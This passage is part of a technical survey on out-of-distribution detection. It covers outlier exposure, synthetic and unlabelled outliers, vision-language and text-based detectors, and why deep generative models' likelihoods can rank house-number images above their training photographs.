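Researchers usually build an outlier set by taking a large collection and deleting the ID classes. In a labelled collection such as ImageNet-22K, they can delete classes by name. A web scrape has no reliable labels, and checking it by hand takes a lot of work.

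Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report results for an outlier pool that still contains ID classes. Their labelled data are CIFAR-10, and their outlier pool is Tiny ImageNet, which includes some of the same classes. The benchmark counts a picture of a dog as ID whichever dataset it comes from. Plain outlier exposure on this pool had an FPR95 of 50.5%, compared with 46.0% for a separately reported classifier trained without outliers. Peng and colleagues attribute the worse result to the difference in image style between the datasets. The loss trains the network to give a confident "dog" for CIFAR-10 dogs and a uniform output for Tiny ImageNet dogs, and the network can do both only by learning which dataset a picture came from.

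A clean outlier set can be small and still work well. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler task in which a single class is ID and every other class is OOD. They used each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as the ID class and took outliers from ImageNet-22K after removing all the ImageNet-1K classes. An ordinary two-way classifier trained on the full outlier set reached an AUROC of 97.7%. With about 256 random outliers, it beat the best earlier method, which used no outliers and reached 91.6%.

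With very few outliers, the shape of the decision boundary matters. An ordinary classifier splits the feature space with a flat boundary, so it accepts anything on the ID side, however far from the ID data. Liznerski and colleagues compared it with hypersphere classification, which trains the network to place ID inputs near the origin. If φ(x) is the feature vector, the loss is

‖φ(x)‖² for an ID input and −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for an outlier

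An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 from the origin has a loss of 2.35, while one at 3 has a loss of only 0.05, so training pushes outliers away, but pushing them very far reduces the loss little. The squared distance is the OOD score. This method did better than the ordinary classifier when there were fewer than about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and fewer than about 32 on ImageNet.

With only one outlier image, hypersphere classification reached an AUROC of 79.3%, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. Liznerski and colleagues found the best image for each class with an evolutionary search that used the test AUROC, so this is the most that a single image could achieve in hindsight. The ordinary classifier reached 75.5% with its best image and 26.3%, far below chance, with its worst. Performance would be unpredictable if the image were chosen without access to the test data.

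More outliers were needed when the ID data combined many classes, as they do for most classifiers. Random photographs were of little use for finding defects in manufactured objects such as screws and bottles. Faulty screws differ from good ones only in small details, and photographs of animals and furniture contain no examples of such differences. On this task, hypersphere classification reached only about 70% and adding outliers hardly helped, while a method based on pretrained features had already reached about 99%.

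Shen and colleagues try to get more out of collected outliers by using them to shape the network's features. Their method, RecOE, scales each feature vector to length one and learns two low-dimensional subspaces, one for ID features and one for outlier features. The columns of the matrices U_in and U_aux are orthonormal directions that span them. Let z_j be the feature vector after subtracting the mean of group j, where j is "in" or "aux". The reconstruction error

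E_j(x) = ‖z_j − U_j U_jᵀ z_j‖²

measures how much of the vector lies outside subspace j. Training lowers E_in for ID inputs and E_aux for outliers, and it penalises an input whose error in the other group's subspace falls below a fixed margin. Another term discourages the subspaces from sharing directions. The OOD score is E_in − E_aux. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data and outliers from the wider ImageNet-21K collection, RecOE had an FPR95 of 36.3%, against 61.9% for plain outlier exposure.

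The gain shrank when Shen and colleagues drew both the ID data and the outliers from ImageNet-1K, using 100 classes for the first and 800 others for the second, which makes it harder to separate the training data by image source. Compared with plain outlier exposure, RecOE lowered FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6%, but AUROC also fell, from 85.8% to 80.8%. The two can move in opposite directions because FPR95 reflects only the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, while AUROC covers all thresholds. The fall in AUROC is too large to come only from thresholds that accept more than 95% of ID images. RecOE must therefore accept more OOD images than plain outlier exposure at some stricter thresholds, which reject more ID images. A hospital prepared to review more of its ordinary scans might do better with plain outlier exposure.

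### Synthetic outliers

Another approach is to generate outliers close to the ID data, in the hope that a tight boundary there will also exclude everything farther away. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator can't tell from real ones. They added a term to the generator's loss that is lower when the classifier's output on the generated images is closer to uniform. The discriminator pulls the images towards the ID data and the new term pulls them towards places where no label fits, so they should end up near the edge of the ID data. They simultaneously trained the classifier to give uniform outputs on these images.

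Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, avoid generating images at all. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) works with the feature vectors in the layer before the logits. It estimates a mean μ_k for each class k and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, draws vectors v from the Gaussian N(μ_k, Σ), and keeps those with

(2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k)) < ε

where d is the number of features. In practice, VOS draws 10,000 vectors per class and keeps the least probable. It then trains the network to separate these virtual outliers from ID features by their energy scores.

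The virtual outliers are closer to the class than "least probable" suggests. With 512 features, the squared distance (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k) averages 512 and has a standard deviation of 32. The most extreme of 10,000 draws has a squared distance of about 640, so it is only about 12% farther from the mean than a typical draw. Its direction is random, whereas a new class would probably differ from the old ones in particular directions.

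Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, produce full images with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates a picture by removing noise from it in many steps. The prompt names an ID class. At each step, the model has a noisy image x_t and predicts the finished image x̂. GOOD passes x̂ to the ID classifier, computes an OOD score G(x̂), and moves the next image in the direction that raises it:

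x_{t−1} = denoise(x_t, x̂) + s₁ ∇_{x_t} G(x̂) + s₂ ∇_{x̂} G(x̂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are step sizes, which absorb constants from the noise schedule. G is the energy score for about half of the images and the distance to the k-th nearest ID example in feature space for the others. Gao and colleagues combine 25 pairs of step sizes, because small steps produce images that still look ID and large ones produce images too easy to reject. Starting from "hen", they get pictures that are recognisably hens but have distorted combs, feathers and claws.

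The table gives their results, averaged over four OOD datasets, for a classifier of 100 ImageNet classes. Dream-OOD is an earlier diffusion method that perturbs the embedding of the text prompt.

| Training outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None, MSP | 48.1 | 90.0 |
| None, energy score | 48.7 | 89.5 |
| GAN | 85.4 | 67.0 |
| VOS | 49.0 | 90.0 |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8 | 92.0 |
| GOOD, energy score | 30.8 | 92.8 |
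| GOOD, combined score | 17.7 | 96.3 |

The GAN outliers made results much worse and also lowered ID accuracy from 87.6% to 79.5%, while VOS made no real difference. GOOD's result of 30.8% is the fairest to compare with the others. The combined score adds the nearest-neighbour distance and sets its weight by comparing the whole test set with held-out ID data. An input's score therefore depends on the rest of the test set, and a deployed system that receives one unknown scan in a thousand would get a much weaker signal for setting the weight.

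None of the networks in the table trained on real outliers. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compares such networks with a method that needs only ID data. The method averages the feature vectors of two images from different classes and trains the network to make these mixtures shorter. In a fully trained classifier, class means tend to lie at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to each other. With ten classes, the midpoint between two means is two-thirds as far from the centre as the means themselves, so mixtures are already shorter and training increases the difference.

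Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD beats outlier exposure on near OOD data for CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 of 51.0%. But Wan and colleagues measured a much lower 30.7% for outlier exposure, also with a ResNet-18. Both teams' baselines without outliers are at about 55%, so the discrepancy probably comes from how each team trained with real outliers. On CIFAR-10, BootOOD's 31.3% is also much worse than the 19.8% that Wan and colleagues found for real outliers. On ImageNet-200, where real outliers barely helped, both approaches have an FPR95 of about 53%. Feature length was the best OOD score for BootOOD on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it accepted 98.8% of OOD images.

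On this evidence, synthetic outliers can work as well as real ones when the available real ones are uninformative, but they do clearly worse when the real ones resemble the OOD inputs in the test. They are most attractive in cases like the chest-scan classifier, whose engineers have plenty of ordinary scans but no relevant outliers. These experiments did not test whether distorted scans would prepare the classifier for a real new disease.

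### Unlabelled deployment data

A deployed classifier already receives inputs from q, mixed with ordinary ones. If a new lung disease has begun to spread, the hospital's recent scans contain examples that nobody has identified yet. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, proposed learning from such a mixture. Their method, WOODS, assumes that a share π of the unlabelled inputs is OOD and that the others follow the same distribution as the training data:

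w(x) = (1 − π) p(x) + π q(x)

WOODS trains a detector and a classifier together to solve

minimise the share of unlabelled inputs that the detector accepts,
subject to: it flags at most a share α of labelled ID inputs,
and the classifier's error on labelled ID inputs is at most τ

WOODS replaces the counts with smooth losses because counts have no useful gradients. It enforces the constraints with an augmented Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty for a constraint while the network violates it.

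Suppose a hospital has 1,000 unlabelled scans, 100 of which show the new disease, and it allows a false alarm rate of 5%. The detector must then accept about 855 of the 900 ordinary scans. If it accepts 875 scans in all, about 20 of them show the new disease, and the only way to lower the total further is to reject more of those 20. This doesn't require knowing which scans show the new disease or how many do.

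The density ratio explains why this works for any π above zero. Dividing w(x) by p(x) gives

w(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π q(x)/p(x)

This rises with q(x)/p(x), so a perfect discriminator between labelled and unlabelled inputs would rank inputs in the best possible order. With real data, π has to be large enough for the OOD inputs to stand out from chance variation. If only 10 of 10,000 unlabelled scans show the new disease, the number of false alarms at a 5% rate has a standard deviation of about 22, more than twice the number of scans with the disease.

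The assumption about the ordinary inputs is more fragile. If the hospital bought a new scanner after collecting its training data, every recent scan looks different from the training scans, and the objective rewards flagging them all. The same problem arises with Tiny ImageNet dogs, which are in-distribution by class but differ in style.

One remedy is to remove the ID inputs from the pool. Earlier methods clustered labelled and unlabelled images together. If one ID class dominated a cluster, they gave that label to all the unlabelled images in it, and they treated the remaining unlabelled images as outliers. Because the features are poor early in training, these methods misclassify many images at first, and the errors affect the next round.

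Peng and colleagues' predictive sample assignment (PSA) sets doubtful images aside instead. It first trains for 30 epochs on labelled data alone, then scores images by their negative energy, so that a higher score means an image is more likely to be in-distribution. Unlabelled images that score above the 90th percentile of labelled scores join the training set with the label the classifier predicts. For CIFAR-10, those below the 30th percentile become outliers, and PSA ignores the rest. PSA repeats this assignment at every epoch, then trains a new network on the final selection. A further loss term pulls images of the same class together in feature space and keeps the selected outliers apart from them.

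On the mixed CIFAR-10 benchmark, PSA had an FPR95 of 13.1%, compared with 22.8% for the best clustering method and 50.5% for unfiltered outlier exposure. Without the doubtful group, PSA's FPR95 rose to 20.5%. The results also depend on the thresholds. Admitting unlabelled images as ID from the 60th percentile upwards, with the outlier threshold at the 10th, gave an FPR95 of 85.3%. Peng and colleagues' chosen setting is the best of the 27 they tried on that benchmark, so 13.1% is probably a little optimistic. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes to separate, PSA still accepted 60.4% of OOD images.

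### Words and text

A vision-language model such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, places pictures and text in the same feature space. Researchers can therefore describe an outlier instead of collecting one. Liznerski and colleagues gave CLIP two captions, "a photo of a" followed by the name of the ID class, and "a photo of something". They multiplied each caption's cosine similarity to the image by 100, applied a softmax, and used the second caption's probability as the OOD score. If the similarities are 0.25 for the first caption and 0.22 for the second, the scaled difference is 3, and the OOD score is 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%.

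With no training images, this method reached an AUROC of 99.9% on the 30 ImageNet classes, 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on textures, but only 59.0% on handwritten digits. Fine-tuning CLIP with ID images and real outliers raised the AUROC on digits to 96.0%. Liznerski and colleagues caution that CLIP may have seen the test's OOD classes during its original training, though CLIP's developers found that removing overlapping images made little difference on average.

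"Something" is a vague description of everything else. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, replace it with thousands of specific words. They take candidates from WordNet, a large English dictionary database, and keep those whose embeddings are least similar to the ID labels. For an image with similarity c_i to ID label i and n_j to negative label j, the OOD score is

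Σ_j exp(n_j/T) / [Σ_i exp(c_i/T) + Σ_j exp(n_j/T)]

where T is a temperature. An airplane sent to a classifier of cats and dogs now matches a word such as "aircraft" far better than "cat". The selection rule limits what the method can do for near OOD inputs, because it discards words close to the ID labels. For the chest-scan classifier, it might drop the names of other lung diseases, and no word list contains the name of a disease that nobody has described.

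For language models, the outliers can be text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses documents from C4, a large web corpus, as outliers for a model that summarises BBC news articles, and web text from the ParaCrawl corpus for a model that translates English into French. The language model stays frozen, and the detector takes as input the embedding vectors that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word).

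Previous detectors averaged these vectors, which can hide an anomaly. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts whose ID tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the OOD tokens lie near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average to zero. AP-OOD learns several query vectors w_j and weights token z_s in proportion to exp(β w_j·z_s), so that each query focuses on particular tokens. Setting β to zero brings back the plain average. If z̄_j(x) is the weighted average for a text and z̄_j(ID) is the corresponding average over the whole ID corpus, the squared distance is

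D²(x) = Σ_j [w_j·z̄_j(x) − w_j·z̄_j(ID)]²

AP-OOD trains with the hypersphere classification loss when outlier text is available, but replaces ‖φ(x)‖² with D² and gives the outliers an adjustable weight. If there is no outlier text, it uses a related loss on ID text alone.

Most of AP-OOD's reported improvement comes from the pooling. Without outlier text, its mean FPR95 on four summarisation datasets was 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier detector that used the same input embeddings. Adding up to 10,000 outlier documents raised AUROC further, and AP-OOD still outperformed three other detectors that used outliers. Translation was much harder, with a mean FPR95 of 70.4% without outliers, compared with 77.1% for the best baseline.

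Hofmann and colleagues point out that large, varied outlier sets don't exist for every task. A system that translates from a less widely spoken language may have little other text in that language to use as outliers. Sound recordings from faulty machines may also be scarce, since faults are rare.

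## Why a generative model's likelihood misleads

In-distribution data are usually plentiful even when outliers are scarce, so the hospital could model its ordinary scans directly. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density p(x) to the training inputs and flagging any input whose density is low, since the classifier probably saw few examples like it. With a classifier trained on cats and dogs, this method would flag a picture of an airplane even if the classifier confidently called it a cat.

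Detecting OOD images by their density requires a good density model, which for images means a deep generative model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested three kinds and found that all of them gave higher densities to some OOD images than to their training images. Researchers still disagree about why, although their explanations overlap more than they conflict.

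### How a model assigns a likelihood

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. The log-likelihood of an image is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pixel values:

log p(x) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

A normalising flow uses an invertible function f to turn an image into a latent vector of the same size, whose density p_z is simple, usually a standard Gaussian. Its log-likelihood is

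log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant, called the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f expands a small region of images, that region covers more of the latent probability, so its density is higher.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a random code. The likelihood of an image is an average over all the codes that could have produced it, and users can only approximate this average.

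Training raises the average log-likelihood of the ID data. Because a density must integrate to one, raising it in one place lowers it somewhere else, and Bishop's plan relies on the density being lowered at OOD inputs. Researchers usually report −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of dimensions, in bits per dimension, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

### The house-number result

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on the house numbers in SVHN. They trained another Glow model on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and tested it on the handwritten digits in MNIST. The table gives the average bits per dimension.

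| Training data | ID training images | ID test images | OOD images | Constant image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels), so the house numbers' advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁰ in density. Bishop's rule would detect random noise, but it would flag most photographs before it flagged a house number. Hendrycks and colleagues' PixelCNN++ failed in the same way on this pair before outlier exposure.

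Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than their own training data. The ImageNet model gave both CIFAR datasets a slightly higher likelihood than ImageNet. PixelCNN and a VAE reproduced the failure on both pairs in the table. However, the failure occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood.

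Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. Histograms showed that the whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so a few extreme images could not explain the averages. The ranking was wrong throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models did not correct it. In the model trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers had a slightly lower latent density than photographs but a much higher volume term. Yet a version of Glow whose volume term was the same for every image still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers.

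### Low variance and low entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean pixel values but less variance. As a one-dimensional example, suppose ID inputs follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. Its log-density is −x²/2 plus a constant. The −x²/2 term averages −0.5 for ID inputs but −0.125 for OOD inputs from N(0, 0.25), which stay closer to the centre. The OOD inputs therefore have a higher average log-likelihood even though the model is perfect.

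For Glow with a constant volume term, a second-order approximation predicts that SVHN will have the higher likelihood regardless of the model's parameters. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the contrast of images, which lowers their variance, the likelihood rose as predicted. The approximation is crude and doesn't cover ordinary Glow, but it explains the one-way pattern.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general version based on entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is. For OOD inputs with density q and a model p_θ,

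E_q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(q ‖ p_θ) − H(q)

Here H(q) is the entropy of the OOD inputs, and KL(q ‖ p_θ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits them. The divergence is never negative and is zero only for a perfect fit. If the OOD inputs are simple enough, their low entropy can outweigh a poor fit.

Li and colleagues describe a case where an accurate density is misleading. Suppose half of the ID pictures show dogs of 1,000 equally common breeds, and half show cats of 10 equally common breeds. Each dog breed then has a probability of 0.05%, and each cat breed 5%. A model that captures these frequencies makes dogs look more OOD than cats because each dog breed is 100 times less likely than each cat breed, although both animals are ordinary inputs.

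Entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure it, but figures from Nalisnick and colleagues provide a bound. A Glow trained on SVHN encoded new house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension, which is an upper bound on their entropy. The CIFAR-10 model encoded them at 2.389, so its divergence from the house-number distribution is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits house numbers badly but still gives them a higher likelihood than photographs.

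The decomposition is an identity, so no experiment can refute it. But it doesn't explain why the divergence is too small to cancel the advantage of low entropy.

### The typical set

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that Bishop's rule fails because it tests for high density instead of membership in the distribution's typical set. The typical set contains the inputs whose negative log-density is close to its average value, the entropy. Nearly all samples fall there, but in high dimensions it may lie far from the point of highest density.

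Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Its log-density is

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

The squared distance from the origin, ‖x‖², is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. At the origin it is zero, so the log-density there is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats (natural-log units) higher than at a typical sample, which makes the density about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high.

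Samples nevertheless rarely fall near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. They concentrate at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, and the probability of a sample falling within half that distance is below 10⁻⁴²⁴. An input at the origin would therefore pass Bishop's test more easily than any sample, even though the distribution would practically never produce it.

Trained models behave similarly. In Nalisnick and colleagues' tests, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they gave the FashionMNIST model, yet they never saw the model generate one. The CIFAR-10 model didn't generate anything like a house number either. Their remedy is to flag inputs with unusually high or unusually low likelihood. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalises this test and reports that it works well on the earlier benchmarks.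 A failure of the plain likelihood test is therefore not clear evidence that the model itself is wrong.

The Gaussian picture does not fully describe ordinary Glow. Images of house numbers had a slightly lower latent density than photographs, so they were farther from the latent origin rather than closer. Their high likelihood came only from the volume term.

Typicality also depends on what one measures. Li and colleagues point out that a sample's average coordinate concentrates as reliably as its distance from the origin. The origin looks typical by average coordinate. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at the typical distance, but its average coordinate is 55 standard deviations from zero. Each point passes one of the two tests, though neither resembles a real sample. The typical set explains how a region can have high density but negligible probability, but it doesn't identify the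 right test for OOD inputs.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

A normalizing flow trained on photographs can give high density to images of house numbers. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes this to the flow's inductive biases, meaning the solutions that its architecture and training favour.

Flows such as Glow and RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into a visible part v and a hidden part h, and transforms the hidden part using two outputs of a neural network, t(v) and s(v):

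h → [h + t(v)] × exp(s(v))

The layer adds the sum of the s values to the log-likelihood. Large s values therefore help raise the likelihood, but they also move the latent vector away from the origin unless h + t(v) is close to zero. So the network learns to make −t(v) a good prediction of the hidden pixels.

Suppose a flow has one such layer and its prediction misses a hidden pixel by r. That pixel contributes s − r²e^{2s}/2 to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. This is largest when e^s = 1/|r|, where it equals −log |r| − 1/2, so halving the error adds log 2 nats, or one bit. Images of house numbers would therefore score about one bit per dimension higher if their pixels could be predicted with about half the error. This seems plausible, because they are mostly patches of even colour.

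Predicting a pixel from its neighbours doesn't require knowing what the picture shows. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP on images of clothing, with pixels hidden in a checkerboard pattern, and it also predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. They then made the layers alternate between hiding the top and bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted poorly, but the next two reproduced the hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network that has seen only clothing can't infer the top of a digit from the bottom, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which the next layer then decoded.

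The evidence for this explanation comes partly from interventions. Detection improved when Kirichenko and colleagues restricted the capacity of the networks inside the coupling layers. Flows explicitly trained to separate two datasets could also give one a high likelihood and the other a low one, so flows are able to represent such a solution, but ordinary likelihood training doesn't lead them to it.

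Coupling layers can't be the whole cause, since PixelCNN and the VAE have none. Li and colleagues found a similar failure in the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet-1K. They scored images by the diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood and measures how well the model removes added noise. Detection worked fairly well for photographs of plants and animals but failed badly for textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, though it had never trained on them. The Diffusion Transformer works on compressed codes rather than raw pixels, so the mechanism must differ in detail, but it too had learned something general enough to work on unfamiliar images.

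### Whether the model is at fault

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set account and attribute the failures to estimation error. They also prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about the OOD inputs. Their account assumes that ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, so the true ID density of a house-number image is zero. A perfect model would then assign house-number images an average log-likelihood of minus infinity, and its divergence from their distribution would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that real models do not behave this way, which suggests that poor fit is part of the problem.

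Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to the assumption because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive. This is correct but does little to support the typical-set account. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a house number differs from the nearest possible CIFAR-10 photograph by about 30 levels per dimension. The noise would have to cover that distance, which would lower the log-density by about 3,072 × 30²/2, or 1.4 million nats. The house numbers' actual advantage in log-density is only about 2,300 nats.

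The dispute depends on probabilities too small to detect with any dataset. Suppose a model generates photographs perfectly except that, with a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁷, it generates a realistic house number instead. Its divergence from house numbers would be about 1,020 bits, the minimum calculated above for the real model. If photographs have sufficiently higher entropy than house numbers, this nearly perfect model still gives house numbers the higher likelihood. Removing the error would improve the average log-likelihood of the training data by about 10⁻³⁰⁷ nats, which is too little for training to correct it. A sample of 50,000 training photographs is also far too small to distinguish such a probability from zero.

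Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath are right that a model can assign the wrong density to out-of-distribution inputs. The usual ways of improving a model, such as training on more data or raising its likelihood on test images, need not correct this error. Kirichenko and colleagues argue more generally that many distributions reach the same training likelihood but assign different densities to other inputs, so the architecture largely determines which one the model learns. The typical-set and entropy accounts explain why a tiny amount of misplaced probability can produce a huge density, while inductive bias explains where the model puts that probability.

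### Better models that detect worse

A density model that fits the ID data better can be a worse detector, so poor fit does not fully explain why likelihood misleads. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). The model is N(μ, 1), so its likelihood ranks inputs by their distance from μ. Setting μ = 0 models the ID data exactly and gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because the detector misses OOD inputs near zero and flags ID inputs far below zero. Moving μ to −1 fits the ID data worse but raises the AUROC to 91.9%. As μ goes to minus infinity, the AUROC reaches 92.1% and the ranking approaches the best possible one, which flags the largest values of x.

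The worse model detects OOD inputs better because its mean happens to be shifted away from them. If the OOD inputs followed N(−2, 1) instead, the model with μ = −1 would do no better than chance, while the accurate one would still reach 85.5%. The example shows that modeling ID data accurately and detecting OOD inputs are different goals, but it gives no reason to prefer bad models when the OOD inputs are unknown.

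Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They modelled the features of an ImageNet classifier as a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, with the covariance estimated from the ID data, which is the model behind the Mahalanobis score. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike, the likelihood of ID data fell steadily while the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. The estimated covariance must have given weight to directions that describe ID features well but don't help detect these new classes.

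They also trained RealNVP models of several sizes on celebrity faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models with the lowest in-distribution likelihoods were poor at detecting the CIFAR-10 images. Detection improved as likelihood rose, but only up to a point, beyond which higher likelihood came with a lower AUROC. Each of these comparisons uses only one pair of datasets, and the turning point might differ for another pair.

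### A change of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument needs no estimation error at all. Whether a scan shows an unknown disease doesn't depend on how a computer stores it, so a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer under any invertible change of representation. Densities fail this requirement. If z = f(x) in one dimension, the density of z is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Suppose a brightness measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so the dark value looks more anomalous. Storing z = x⁴ instead loses no information, but it changes the density to 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), which is 50 for the dark value and 0.62 for the bright one. The bright value now looks more anomalous, although the measurements are the same. Storing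 z = x² would make the density 1 everywhere, so Bishop's rule and the typicality test could not distinguish between values.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. In two or more dimensions, it can swap the densities of an ID input and an OOD input while leaving the distribution unchanged. So mapping the data to a standard Gaussian, as flows do, doesn't determine which points are anomalous.

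In another constructed example, which uses ordinary colour values, most pixels are nearly black and a few are white. The black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so both have the same density. A slightly lighter shade of near-black has a lower density than either, so a perfect density model would flag that shade and accept the white pixels, even though anyone looking at the picture would notice the white ones.

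Changes like these are less contrived than they seem, because cameras and image formats already transform images, and the hospital's new scanner might store brightness on a different scale. But the argument shows only that density can't guarantee detection. It doesn't explain why house numbers score higher when images are stored in the usual way. It also doesn't apply directly to the PixelCNN result, because that model assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and relabelling those values doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh reply that someone still has to choose the discrete categories.

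A change of coordinates divides two densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Bishop's rule assumes a flat density for OOD inputs, so applying it to brightness stored as x⁴ rather than x means assuming a different distribution for them. With corrected scores, such as likelihood ratios and adjustments for image complexity, researchers choose this assumption deliberately instead of letting the coordinates determine it.

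## Corrected likelihoods and other generative scores

The most direct way to correct a misleading likelihood p(x) is to compare it with a second density, as the ideal score q(x)/p(x) does. Other methods use a single generative model but score an input by something other than its raw likelihood, such as how typical that likelihood is or how well the model reconstructs the input.

### A background model

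Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blamed the misleading likelihoods on background, such as the black pixels around a digit, which can dominate an image's likelihood while revealing little about its content. They train one model on the ID data and a second, the background model, on copies of the same data in which randomly chosen pixels have random values. The changes should destroy the object but leave the background statistics mostly intact. The score is

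LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_bg(x)

and a low value suggests an OOD input. Suppose an image consists of a background b and an object o that are independent of each other. The score then splits into two parts:

LLR(x) = [log p(b) − log p_bg(b)] + [log p(o) − log p_bg(o)]

If both models fit the background equally well, the first bracket is zero and only the object affects the score. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) points out that the method depends on this condition and needs two settings, one for the perturbation and one for the background model's regularisation. In a chest scan, it isn't clear what the background is. A diffuse infection changes the texture of the lung, which a background model might learn to predict.

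Reported results for Ren and colleagues' method conflict. They reported an AUROC of 91.2% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from the house numbers in SVHN. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later test by Morningstar and colleagues in which the method reached only 6.4% on the same pair. Plain likelihood gets about 8%, so the correction seems to have had no useful effect in the later test.

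### Compressed size as a second model

Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with an ordinary image compressor. They had noticed that generative models give simple images high likelihoods. When they simplified random noise by averaging it over larger and larger blocks, its likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose steadily. Across twelve datasets, the correlation between an image's compressed size and its log-likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 was between −0.90 and −0.96. Compressed size alone had an AUROC of 7.7% for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, almost exactly as bad as the likelihood's.

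Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high score suggests an OOD input. The score is a likelihood ratio because a lossless compressor implies a probability distribution. An image compressed to n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ under that distribution, so shorter files correspond to more probable images.

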